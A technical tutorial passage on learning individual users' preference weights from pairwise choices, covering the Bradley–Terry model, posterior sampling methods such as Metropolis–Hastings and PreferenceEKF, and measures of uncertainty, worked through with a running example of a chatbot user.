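# Measuring and using uncertainty in user preference models learned from pairwise comparisons

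## What is a user preference model, and why does it stay uncertain?

A user preference model is a statistical model of what one person likes. It scores every option so that a system can rank options the person has never seen. A common way to learn the scores, used for recommender systems, robots and language models, is to ask the person to choose between two options at a time. People find this easier than rating. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that people judge tastes, colours and other subjective qualities more easily when they have only a few items to consider, and the method needs no measuring scale. But each choice carries little information, so after a handful of choices, quite different descriptions of the person remain plausible.

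One of Bradley's examples shows why the model should describe a single person. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each taster judged each diet in ten comparisons. The first taster chose the first diet once, while the second chose it seven times. When both tasters' results are added together, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which makes both tasters look nearly indifferent.

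### From features to a predicted choice

Ana uses a chatbot. Now and then the system shows her two answers to the same question and asks which she prefers, which is one pairwise comparison. It describes each answer x by two numbers from 0 to 10, one for brevity and one for depth, and these make up the feature vector φ(x). Ana's preference weights, w, say how much she values each feature. They are non-negative and sum to 1, so the weight on brevity alone determines both. The utility of an answer is the weighted sum

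u(x) = w·φ(x) = (weight on brevity × brevity) + (weight on depth × depth).

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies the same set-up, with features between 0 and 1. Linearity is restrictive because an extra point of depth must add as much value to an exhaustive answer as to a shallow one. Some tastes do not fit a linear model at all. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the example of a woman with three favourite room temperatures, one each for exercise, work and rest, whose preferences no single weight on temperature could represent.

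Ana will not always choose the answer with the higher utility. The Bradley–Terry model makes her choice a matter of probability:

P(Ana prefers x to y) = σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as the utility of x increases relative to the other option's. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on depth. Answer A scores 8 for brevity and 3 for depth, so its utility is 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.5. Answer B scores 4 and 9, so its utility is 2.8 + 2.7 = 5.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so Ana should choose A roughly three times in four.

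The idea of treating choices this way goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who judges the same pair several times does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of each item fluctuates around a typical value, so that the share of verdicts in favour of one item measures its distance from the other. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula, in which item i has a positive worth π_i and beats item j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Writing each worth as e^u turns this into the logistic rule above. Thurstone's version uses a bell curve instead of a logistic one, but Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice. The entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits A. Springall with a later version in which the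 logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of its measured characteristics. These weights are preference weights in the sense used here.

### How an answer counts as evidence

The system does not know Ana's weights and has to infer them from her choices. Suppose she picks A over B. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that choice had a probability of 0.73. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B's utility would be 3 points higher than A's, and the probability would have been only 0.05. Her choice is therefore about 15 times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second.

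If the noise in each answer is independent of the noise in the others, the probabilities multiply. Let x_i be the option Ana chose in comparison i and y_i the one she passed over. The likelihood of all n answers is

p(answers | w) = σ(w·[φ(x_1) − φ(y_1)]) × … × σ(w·[φ(x_n) − φ(y_n)]).

Bayes' rule combines this with a prior p(w), which expresses how plausible each set of weights was before Ana answered anything:

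p(w | answers) = p(answers | w) × p(w) / p(answers).

The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ana then makes two more comparisons, preferring C (brevity 9, depth 2) to D (3, 6), and then F (5, 9) to E (7, 1). The table shows the calculation for five candidate weights on brevity, all equally plausible at the start.

| Weight on brevity | P(A over B) | P(C over D) | P(F over E) | Likelihood | Posterior |
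|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.187 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 26% |

After three answers, it is very unlikely that Ana cares mostly about depth, but she could still weigh the two features equally or care about little except brevity. A real system covers every value between 0 and 1, usually with many more features. It cannot list all the possibilities, so it has to draw samples from the posterior.

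### Why the posterior stays wide

The simplest reason is that the model has seen too few answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate the woman with three favourite temperatures and have her compare 19 pairs of temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees without error. Their model, which allows utility to be any smooth curve, remains uncertain whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, it gives a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20, although she never compared those two directly. Since she made no errors, the uncertainty after 19 comparisons came entirely from having too few answers.

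People make mistakes or change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about the user, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts that people repeat stronger preferences more often, though with only ten participants the exact figures are imprecise. If every failure to repeat was a reversal, we would expect a 68% repeat rate from people who pick their favoured answer 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

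Noise of this size rules out deleting every set of weights that conflicts with an answer. If Ana's true weight on brevity is 0.7, she has a 27% chance of choosing B over A, and that choice would delete every weight above 0.6, including the true one. *Preference Construction* (2025) gives this as a reason to assign a probability to every possible preference model, so that a misleading answer makes the true model less probable but does not eliminate it. In its tests, performance improved gradually as the number of comparisons rose from 20 to 80.

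A comparison that doesn't force a trade-off between features reveals little about a person's weights, however carefully they answer. Suppose two answers have the same depth and one scores 4 points higher on brevity. Whatever Ana's weights, she has no reason to prefer the longer one. The probability that she chooses the shorter one is 0.94 if her weight on brevity is 0.7 and 0.77 if it is 0.3, so that choice favours 0.7 over 0.3 by only 1.2 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 for A and B. Ge and colleagues prove that if the person never errs and one option in every pair is ahead on every feature, no number of answers reveals anything about the weights. Bradley–Terry noise helps here because the frequency of wrong choices depends on the size of the utility gap, and so on the weights, but measuring that frequency takes many answers.

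The same theorem shows that predicting a person's answers is different from learning their weights. In the extreme case, a system could predict every further answer of the same kind perfectly and still have no information about the weights. The problem would show up only when the system had to choose between a short answer and a deep one. Well-chosen questions avoid this. If Ana never erred, the system could pick each pair so that the weight at which she would be indifferent fell in the middle of the remaining range, and seven answers would fix her weight on brevity to within 0.01. If her answers were noisy, the system would have to repeat questions, and pairs closer to a tie would need more repetitions.

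More comparisons do not help with features the model lacks. If Ana likes worked examples, which tend to appear in long, thorough answers, a system that records only brevity and depth may conclude that she values depth. Bradley, drawing on long experience of food and consumer tests, says the model usually fits well, and that when it fails, one of the items often has a characteristic the others lack. Stored facts about a user do not automatically fill the gap either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer written with access to their personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without that access in 41.9%.

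Some preferences also can't be learned from questions about single cases. Ana might want variety over a day, so that the answer she wants now depends on the answers she gets later. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies the more serious example of a person who wants an automated rule to spread harm fairly across groups. That person's choice in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others. The paper shows that the strongest such priorities can't be detected from case-by-case comparisons, even when the analyst knows they may exist.

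### Two reasons for a prediction of one half

Answer G scores 8 for brevity and 3 for depth, and answer H scores 3 for brevity and 8 for depth. Ben's answers to hundreds of questions have established that he weighs brevity and depth equally. G and H therefore have the same utility for him, and the predicted probability that he picks G is 0.5. Chloe signed up this morning, so every weight on brevity from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for her. Averaging the predicted probability over all those weights also gives exactly 0.5.

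Both predictions are 0.50, but for different reasons. Ben's reflects response noise. He is indifferent and chooses at random, so the system would learn nothing from another answer. Chloe's mostly reflects residual uncertainty, because she may well have a firm preference that the system has not yet learned. If she picks G once, the predicted probability that she would pick it again rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while Ben's would stay at 0.50 after another answer. A system that uses only the predicted probability cannot tell which of them is worth questioning further.

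Machine-learning papers often call the first kind aleatoric, or data, uncertainty and the second kind epistemic. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024), a paper on judgements of image quality, describes aleatoric uncertainty as variability inherent in the data. The direct way to measure it is to repeat questions. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of personalised robot behaviour, repeats the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant to separate real differences between people from inconsistent or accidental answers.

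Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where a person has little reason to choose either option, from conflict, where strong reasons favor each. Ben's choice between G and H is closer to conflict, since each answer beats the other by 5 points on something he cares about. The Bradley–Terry model predicts one half for his choice, as it would for two nearly identical answers, because it uses only the net difference in utility. A question that forces a choice doesn't reveal the distinction either. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

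### Why weights need normalising

Utilities have no natural zero. Adding 100 to the utility of every answer leaves all of Ana's choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between utilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that, with many users, each user's scores can shift by a separate constant without affecting the predictions. Bradley and Terry's convention that the worths of all items sum to 1 removes only this ambiguity, because multiplying every worth by a constant is the same as adding a constant to every utility.

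Utilities have no natural unit either, so Thurstone had to choose one. He used the amount by which perceptions of a particular specimen fluctuate. Benavoli and Azzimonti likewise divide utility by the size of the noise, because near-ties and errors depend on this ratio. Suppose a system fits preference weights without any restriction and gets (0.7, 0.3) for Ana and (2.1, 0.9) for Dan. Both trade brevity against depth at 7 to 3. Dan's weights are three times as large because he answers more consistently, not because he cares three times as much about brevity. He would choose A over B with probability 0.95, while Ana would do so with probability 0.73.

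Dividing each person's weights by their sum gives (0.7, 0.3) for both Ana and Dan and leaves a separate multiplier for consistency, 1 for Ana and 3 for Dan. Flanigan and Si set up their model this way, with weights that sum to 1 and a parameter β for the noise. The division matters just as much when comparing several plausible sets of weights for the same person, because otherwise uncertainty about how consistently Ana answers would look like uncertainty about what she values. But the division is a convention and does not show that Ana and Dan gain equally from a better answer. The weights also depend on the units of the features, so scoring depth out of 100 would change them even if Ana's tastes stayed the same.

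### What a single best estimate hides

Many systems keep only the most probable weights. After Ana's three answers, the most probable weight on brevity is 0.7. Suppose the chatbot must choose between K (brevity 10, depth 2) and L (brevity 6, depth 9). With a brevity weight of 0.7, K has a utility of 7.6 and L has 6.9, so the chatbot sends K. With a weight of 0.5, K has 6.0 and L has 7.5, so L is clearly better. The table gives about a one in five chance that Ana's weight on brevity is 0.5 or less. The estimate of 0.7 doesn't show this, and it would be the same number if it were based on three hundred answers.

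If Ana were picking from a list herself, this would hardly matter, since she could ignore the ranking. It matters more when the system acts for her, for example by replying to a colleague, because nobody checks the choice before it takes effect. The posterior at least shows that K is a risky choice and that asking Ana might be worth the interruption.

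## How are plausible weights sampled from a user's answers?

Five candidate weights gave only a rough picture of what Ana's three answers imply. With two features, a computer can work out the full posterior directly. Write b for her weight on brevity. If every b is equally plausible at the start, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood

L(b) = σ(10b − 6) × σ(10b − 4) × σ(8 − 10b),

and dividing by the area under this curve, about 0.191, turns it into a probability distribution. Its mean is 0.71 and its standard deviation 0.14, and it leaves an 8% chance that b is below 0.5. The earlier table gave 20% to weights of 0.5 or less because the candidate 0.5 had to stand for everything between 0.4 and 0.6.

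With more features, the area becomes a volume in many dimensions, and no simple formula gives it. Some priors are conjugate to their likelihoods, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. For example, a beta prior on the probability that a coin lands heads gives a beta posterior after any number of tosses. *Preference Construction* notes that the usual priors on preference models are not conjugate to the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so the normalising integral has no closed form. A grid also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. For ten features, with weights in steps of 0.01 that sum to 1, it would have more than four trillion points.

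Sampling makes it unnecessary to compute the integral. If we draw a thousand weight vectors from the posterior, we can estimate the chance that b is below 0.5 by the share of vectors in which it is. We can estimate the probability that Ana picks one answer over another by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the same vectors.

### Metropolis–Hastings, step by step

The standard way to draw such samples is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It builds a chain of weight vectors, where each vector is either a random modification of the previous one or a copy of it. The algorithm chooses between the two using only the ratio of their posterior probabilities, in which the unknown volume cancels out. In the pseudocode, score(w) means likelihood times prior.

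```
w ← any valid weights
repeat B + N × T times:
    v ← w plus a random change
    if v is valid (no negative weights, sum of 1):
        r ← score(v) / score(w)
        draw u at random between 0 and 1
        if u < r: w ← v
    after the first B steps, save w at every T-th step
```

Suppose Ana's chain starts at b = 0.5, where the likelihood is 0.187. The first proposal is 0.7, with a likelihood of 0.509. The ratio is 2.7, and since u never exceeds 1, the chain moves to 0.7. The next proposal is 0.9, with a likelihood of 0.254 and a ratio of 0.50. This time u is 0.31, so the chain moves to 0.9 even though it is less plausible than 0.7. The third proposal is 0.3, with a ratio of only 0.05. Here u is 0.62, so the chain stays at 0.9, and 0.9 counts a second time.

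This rule produces the right proportions because the moves balance. The weight 0.7 is twice as plausible as 0.9. If the chain proposes the move between them equally often in both directions, it accepts every move from 0.9 to 0.7 and half of the moves back. The two flows are equal only when the chain is at 0.7 twice as often. (If proposals favour one direction, the ratio needs a correction factor.)

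The algorithm discards the first B steps, called the burn-in, because they still depend on the arbitrary starting point. Saving only every T-th step, called thinning, reduces the number of near-duplicates to store but adds no information.

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) uses this algorithm to learn how much a chatbot user values qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. After each answer, the method starts a chain at the previous estimate, discards the first 50,000 steps and then keeps every tenth. It draws each proposal uniformly from the whole set of valid weights, which is easy to program but leads to most proposals being rejected once the posterior is narrow. If only one proposal in a hundred is accepted, about nine in ten of the saved samples will be copies of the one before. Flanigan and Si use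 hit-and-run proposals, which pick a random direction from the current weights and move along it. If a move would leave the valid region, their sampler reflects it back inside. They keep 200 samples.

More elaborate samplers use the slope of the posterior to make long moves that still have a good chance of being accepted. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one of these, the No-U-Turn Sampler, to personalise a model by blending specialised versions of it. They sample the user's consistency together with the weights and then discard the consistency values, so the spread of the weights accounts for uncertainty about how noisy the user's answers are.

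### Learning how a car should drive

Robotics researchers used sampled weights well before chatbot developers did. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used them to learn how people would like an autonomous car to drive. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical score, so the system showed them two trajectories and asked which they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of trajectory features. The system generated continuous trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, with other vehicles on the road, instead of picking pairs from a stored list. It chose the pair expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible weights.

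The distribution over weights was log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, so it has no separate peaks at which a chain could get stuck. Ana's posterior is also log-concave, as is any Bradley–Terry posterior with linear utility and a flat prior. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions needed. In driving experiments, their method reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate them. They then ran a study with real users.

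*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, reports that later work found that optimising the volume criterion was ill-posed and often produced pairs of very similar trajectories. If the two trajectories are identical, for example, either answer has probability one half under every weight vector. The update then halves every weight vector's score, which counts as removing half the "volume" even though the vectors' relative plausibility is unchanged. The later work instead chose questions by how much information their answers carry about the weights, which is zero for a pair of identical trajectories.

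### When every answer is a hard constraint

If a person never errs, choosing x over y means that w·[φ(x) − φ(y)] is positive. Each answer cuts the space of weights with a plane and rules out one side. Ana's choice of A over B would mean b > 0.6, C over D would mean b > 0.4, and F over E would mean b < 0.8. Together, these would leave the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, with every weight in it equally plausible. The Bradley–Terry posterior gives that interval a probability of only about 50%.

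Hit-and-run sampling can draw weights from the region that remains. From a point inside the region, it picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction leaves the region on each side, and jumps to a random point between those two boundary points, so every sample satisfies the constraints. This is much more efficient than drawing weights from the whole space and discarding those that break a constraint. If each answer halves the region, only about one such draw in a million survives 20 answers. A linear program can supply the starting point for hit-and-run. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses one to find weights that satisfy every noiseless comparison, though on its own this gives only one set of weights and no measure of spread.

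As Ana's example showed, a single wrong answer can rule out the true weights. It can also leave no valid weights at all. *Preference Construction* compared a method based on hard constraints with a Bayesian one. On one dataset, the hard-constraint method scored higher at recovering the correct order of pairs when every answer was right (0.959 against 0.936). The two methods were level when 10% of the answers were biased, and the Bayesian method scored higher when 30% were (0.856 against 0.799).

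Oh and colleagues also use each answer to divide the possible weights with a plane, but they downweight the conflicting side without ruling it out. Each answer multiplies the score of weights that agree with it by 1 − γ and the score of weights that conflict with it by γ, a number between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.2, each conflicting answer makes a weight vector four times less plausible relative to one that agrees. In a simulated summarisation task where about 23% of answers were wrong, this rule mispredicted 5.8% of choices after 20 questions, compared with 25.7% for a standard Bradley–Terry update. After 100 questions, the error rates were 2.8% and 6.4%.

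Their theoretical argument against the standard update covers a narrow case, in which the user never errs but is modelled with a fixed amount of noise. Nearly all the questions concern a feature on which one option is simply better, and the answers push the estimate towards that feature however little the user values it. A sampler that also learns the user's consistency, like that of Shen and colleagues, would avoid this problem because it could estimate the noise as close to zero.

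### Cheaper approximations

Running a long chain after every answer can be too slow, so many systems replace it with something quicker.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and centres a Gaussian on them, whose variance depends on how sharply the posterior curves there. For Ana's three answers it gives a centre of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.15, very close to the correct figures. It also gives a 3% chance that b exceeds 1, which would mean she dislikes depth. The approximation is much worse after her first answer alone, because the posterior rises all the way to b = 1 and the curvature at that edge implies a standard deviation of 0.75 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. In simulations with 10 and 25 comparisons, Shen and colleagues also found that the Laplace intervals they tested were far wider than those from sampling.

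Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness, for an approximation q and a posterior p, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence ∫ q log(q/p). It penalises q heavily for putting probability where p has almost none, and much less for missing places where p has some, so the result is often too narrow. *Preference Construction* uses this method because its planning of future questions requires a fresh posterior many times over, and each fit takes under a second. (Some personalised reward models go further and train a network to output the distribution directly from a user's answers.)

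The choice of distribution family also limits how the sampled weights can vary together. *Preference Construction* uses the Dirichlet family, whose samples are non-negative and sum to 1, and in which any two weights are negatively correlated. Suppose a user's answers show that she values brevity and clarity about equally, but not how much either matters compared with depth. Her plausible weights on brevity and clarity then rise and fall together, which no Dirichlet distribution can represent.

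The bootstrap refits the model many times, each time to a random selection of the user's answers, drawn with replacement. With few answers, the refits can be erratic. For Ana, 8 of the 27 equally likely selections leave out her choice of F over E. Her remaining answers all favour brevity, so about 30% of the refits put b at exactly 1. The bootstrap also misses uncertainty about features the questions never tested, because every refit gives them the same default value. In the simulations by Shen and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true values less often than they should have.

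An ensemble is a set of models trained from different random starts, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. This suits neural networks because it needs only ordinary training. But the models are not draws from a posterior. Their disagreement depends on how they were initialised and trained, and they can all make the same mistake.

### Reward models that are neural networks

When a neural network computes the utility, its parameters replace the preference weights. There may be thousands or billions of them, and their posterior can have many peaks. One compromise is to train the network normally and sample only the last layer's weights. That layer is usually a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so this is the linear problem again, with a learned φ(x). This approach ignores uncertainty about the learned features.

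Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep uncertainty about the whole network but allow it to vary in only a few directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight comparisons and records 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A matrix decomposition of the snapshots gives 200 directions in which the parameters moved most. From then on the parameters are

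θ(z) = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the end point of the initial training, A holds the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. A Gaussian over z needs a 200 × 200 covariance matrix, whereas one over the full network, with its several thousand parameters, would need millions of entries.

An extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates this Gaussian after each answer. Let μ and Σ be its mean and covariance, p the predicted probability that the person prefers the first option, and y the answer, 1 or 0. For a single yes-or-no measurement, the update is

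H is the gradient of p with respect to z, evaluated at μ. The update uses H to compute S = HΣHᵀ + V and K = ΣHᵀ / S. It then replaces μ with μ + K(y − p) and Σ with Σ − KSKᵀ.

V allows for noise in the answer. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves, and a surprising answer moves it further. The gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), so comparisons with an obvious winner have little effect. After the update, we can sample a hundred plausible networks by drawing a hundred values of z and computing θ(z) for each.

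The filter treats the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near μ, which can cause errors. If b starts with a mean of 0.5 and the variance of a uniform distribution, and V is 0.07 as in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, a single update on Ana's first answer gives a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The exact values are 0.76 and 0.17, so the filter moves the mean too far and underestimates the uncertainty. PreferenceEKF recalculates the line five times per answer, which improved its predictions.

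Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each method received 60 further comparisons from a simulated person who gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes when choosing its own questions, compared with 354.6 for Laplace and 780.2 for last-layer sampling. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than the ensemble, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network) and Laplace. Its difference from last-layer sampling was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

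PreferenceEKF is faster partly because it processes only the newest answer, while the other methods retrained on all of them. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' computation to match, PreferenceEKF was still the fastest, but the methods based on ordinary training no longer learned properly. PreferenceEKF also predicted better, but it was often ahead before the 60 questions began. Choosing its questions for their expected information was not significantly better than choosing them at random (p = 0.077), though it helped the ensemble a great deal. PreferenceEKF's lead in prediction may therefore come more from a sensible starting distribution than from better questions.

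The approach is also limited by its use of a single Gaussian, which has only one peak. Neither PreferenceEKF nor the methods it was compared with predicted well on answers pooled from many real annotators. The results were sensitive to the noise settings. Zhou and Biyik tested small networks and say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model.

### Checking that the samples represent the posterior

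A chain can look stable even when it has explored only part of the posterior. The basic precaution is to run several chains from widely separated starting points, such as b = 0.05 and b = 0.95, and check whether they agree. Oh and colleagues start each new chain at the last estimate, which saves time but makes this failure harder to notice.

R̂ is a common measure of agreement between chains. For long chains it is roughly √((W + B)/W), where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means. If two of Ana's chains averaged 0.66 and 0.76, each with a standard deviation of 0.14, R̂ would be about 1.12. Many statisticians now want it below 1.01, so these chains should run for longer. For neural networks, comparing the chains' predictions is better than comparing their parameters, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing any prediction.

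Even chains that agree may contain little information, since each sample resembles the one before. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would be equally informative:

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where ρ_k is the correlation between samples k steps apart. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, 1,000 samples are worth only 53. The estimated 8% chance that b is below 0.5 would then have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. With 200 independent samples it would be about 2.

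These checks apply to chains. To test any method, including the approximations, one can invent users with known weights, simulate their answers and count how often the resulting intervals contain the true weights. When Shen and colleagues did this with users drawn from their own model and prior, their 90% intervals for the weights, scaled by the user's consistency, contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and contained the true values about as often. The sampler was working correctly, but so few answers provided very little information about 16 or more weights.

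## How are the samples turned into a measure of uncertainty?

Suppose the sampler returns five weight vectors for Ana, each giving the weight on brevity and then the weight on depth: (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). A real system would draw hundreds, but five are few enough to work through by hand, and their mean and spread are close to those of her exact posterior. Brevity matters at least as much as depth in all five, but the vectors vary in how much more it matters. There are several ways to measure this variation, and they can rank the same two users in opposite orders.

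### Spread of the weights

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of each weight. The five weights on brevity differ from their mean of 0.7 by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The average squared difference is 0.02, and its square root is 0.141. The weight on depth has the same standard deviation because it is always 1 minus the weight on brevity. (Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians often do with small samples, would give 0.158.)

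An interval is easier to explain to a user. Ana's exact posterior puts 90% of its probability between 0.46 and 0.94. With a thousand samples, we could estimate this interval by sorting them and dropping the lowest 50 and the highest 50. Five samples are too few for this method, because 5% of five is less than one sample.

With many features, a system can summarize the uncertainty in all the weights as one number computed from their covariance matrix. This matrix has each weight's variance on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For Ana, both diagonal entries are 0.02 and the other two are both −0.02. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, 0.04, and gives the total variance. The determinant also accounts for correlations, and its logarithm measures the volume of the cloud of samples.

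Ana's determinant is 0.02 × 0.02 − (−0.02) × (−0.02) = 0. Its logarithm is minus infinity, which would mean that there is no uncertainty about her weights. The determinant is zero because her weights sum to 1, so the samples lie on a line, which has no area. We can avoid this by dropping one weight before computing the determinant. That leaves the single variance 0.02, whose natural logarithm is −3.9. With more features, the determinant is the same whichever weight we drop. Adding a small constant to the diagonal also avoids the zero, but then the result depends mainly on the constant. Adding 0.001 gives a logarithm of −10.1, and adding 0.000001 gives −17.0.

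The log-determinant can also be low when one feature's weight is almost unknown. Suppose two free weights have standard deviations of 0.283 and 0.003 for one user, and 0.032 each for another. The determinant is slightly smaller for the first user, although one of that user's weights could be almost anything. The trace is larger for the first user, 0.08 against 0.002, but it ignores correlations and so doesn't show whether one answer would settle several weights at once.

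### Direction

If only the trade-off between features matters, we can compare the directions of the weight vectors and ignore their lengths. We first divide each of Ana's vectors by its length, which turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.994, 0.110). The cosine between two of the resulting vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The closest pair has a cosine of 0.991, and the pair furthest apart, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine of 0.781. The mean over all ten pairs is 0.930.

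Robotics papers often score a learned model by its alignment, which is the average cosine between the samples and the person's true weights. This works in simulation, where the experimenter chose the true weights. A deployed system doesn't have the true weights, but if its posterior is right, they can be treated as another sample from that posterior. The mean cosine between pairs of samples is therefore the expected alignment.

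Another common measure is the length of the average of the five scaled vectors, which is 0.971 here. It would be 1 if the samples all agreed, and it gets shorter as they cancel out. With M samples and a mean pairwise cosine c, the squared length is (1 + (M − 1)c)/M, so either measure can be calculated from the other. But when there are few samples, they seem to agree more if judged by the length than by the mean cosine. Five mutually perpendicular vectors have a mean cosine of 0, yet their average has a length of 0.45.

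The direction of the average vector does not measure uncertainty. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, point out that a single error-free answer can leave half of all directions possible, with their average pointing exactly at the truth. The estimate would get a perfect score even though individual samples were up to 90 degrees off. In two dimensions, the average vector would have a length of only 0.64, so its length does reflect the uncertainty.

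Disagreement in direction is also useful for choosing questions. *CRED* (2026), a method for teaching robots, picks sampled weight vectors that are far apart in cosine distance and finds the best behaviour under each one. It then searches these behaviours for the most informative pair.

### Entropy and remaining volume

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, without assuming any particular shape. For a continuous distribution, the entropy in bits is H(w) = −E[log₂ p(w)]. It falls by one bit when the plausible range halves. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, and Ana's posterior has an entropy of −0.80 bits, so her three answers have provided 0.8 bits of information. The negative sign has no special meaning. Expressing the weights as percentages would add 6.6 bits to both figures, so only differences between entropies are informative.

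We can't compute the entropy directly from a list of samples. Treating the five vectors as equally likely outcomes gives log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, however spread out they are. The usual shortcut is to fit a Gaussian to the samples and use its entropy, which depends only on the determinant of its covariance. For one free weight with variance σ², the entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). When σ² = 0.02, this gives −0.77 bits, close to the exact value.

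Remaining volume is a simpler version of the same idea that assumes people never err. If we treat Ana's three answers as hard constraints, they leave a fifth of the original range. That is 2.3 bits of information, about three times what the answers provide under the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model never rules out a weight completely, so the volume never shrinks, but we can convert entropy into an equivalent range. Ana's posterior has the same entropy as a uniform distribution over 57% of the original range.

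Counting in bits is convenient because each error-free answer keeps some fraction of the volume, and when the fractions multiply, the bits add. Mirenzi and Admoni use this to show how much a system can learn by choosing its own questions. If one answer would keep a fraction m of the volume, the system expects to gain −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits, which is never more than 1. A person who knows the target can do better, for example by choosing a pair whose answer rules out three quarters of the volume, which is worth two bits. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, with 10 to 30 features, reaching an alignment of 0.8 took about 1.6 questions per feature when the system chose them and about 0.8 questions per feature when a fully informed teacher did.

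Volume can make progress look better than it is when there are many features. If 20 well-chosen answers reduce a 20-dimensional volume by a factor of a million, the system may have only halved the plausible range of each weight. Dividing the information gained, in bits, by the number of free weights gives a fairer figure.

### Forecasting what an answer would teach

The measures so far describe the system's current uncertainty. To choose its next question, the system needs to estimate how much an answer would help. Volume removal and information gain are two such estimates, and both use only the probability of each answer under each sample.

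K scores 10 on brevity and 2 on depth, while L scores 6 on brevity and 9 on depth. If Ana's weight on brevity is b, K's utility exceeds L's by 11b − 7. The five samples of b give probabilities of 0.95, 0.86, 0.67, 0.40 and 0.18 that she would choose K, with a mean of 0.61.

Volume removal measures how much of the samples' total score the update is expected to remove before renormalising. If Ana chooses K, each sample's score is multiplied by its probability of K, so on average 0.61 remains and 0.39 is removed. If she chooses L, 0.61 is removed. The expected loss is 0.61 × 0.39 + 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.48. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a more cautious version that counts only the smaller of the two losses.

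Information gain compares two entropies of the answer. If p̄ is the mean probability and p_i the probability under sample i, then

information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p_i), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

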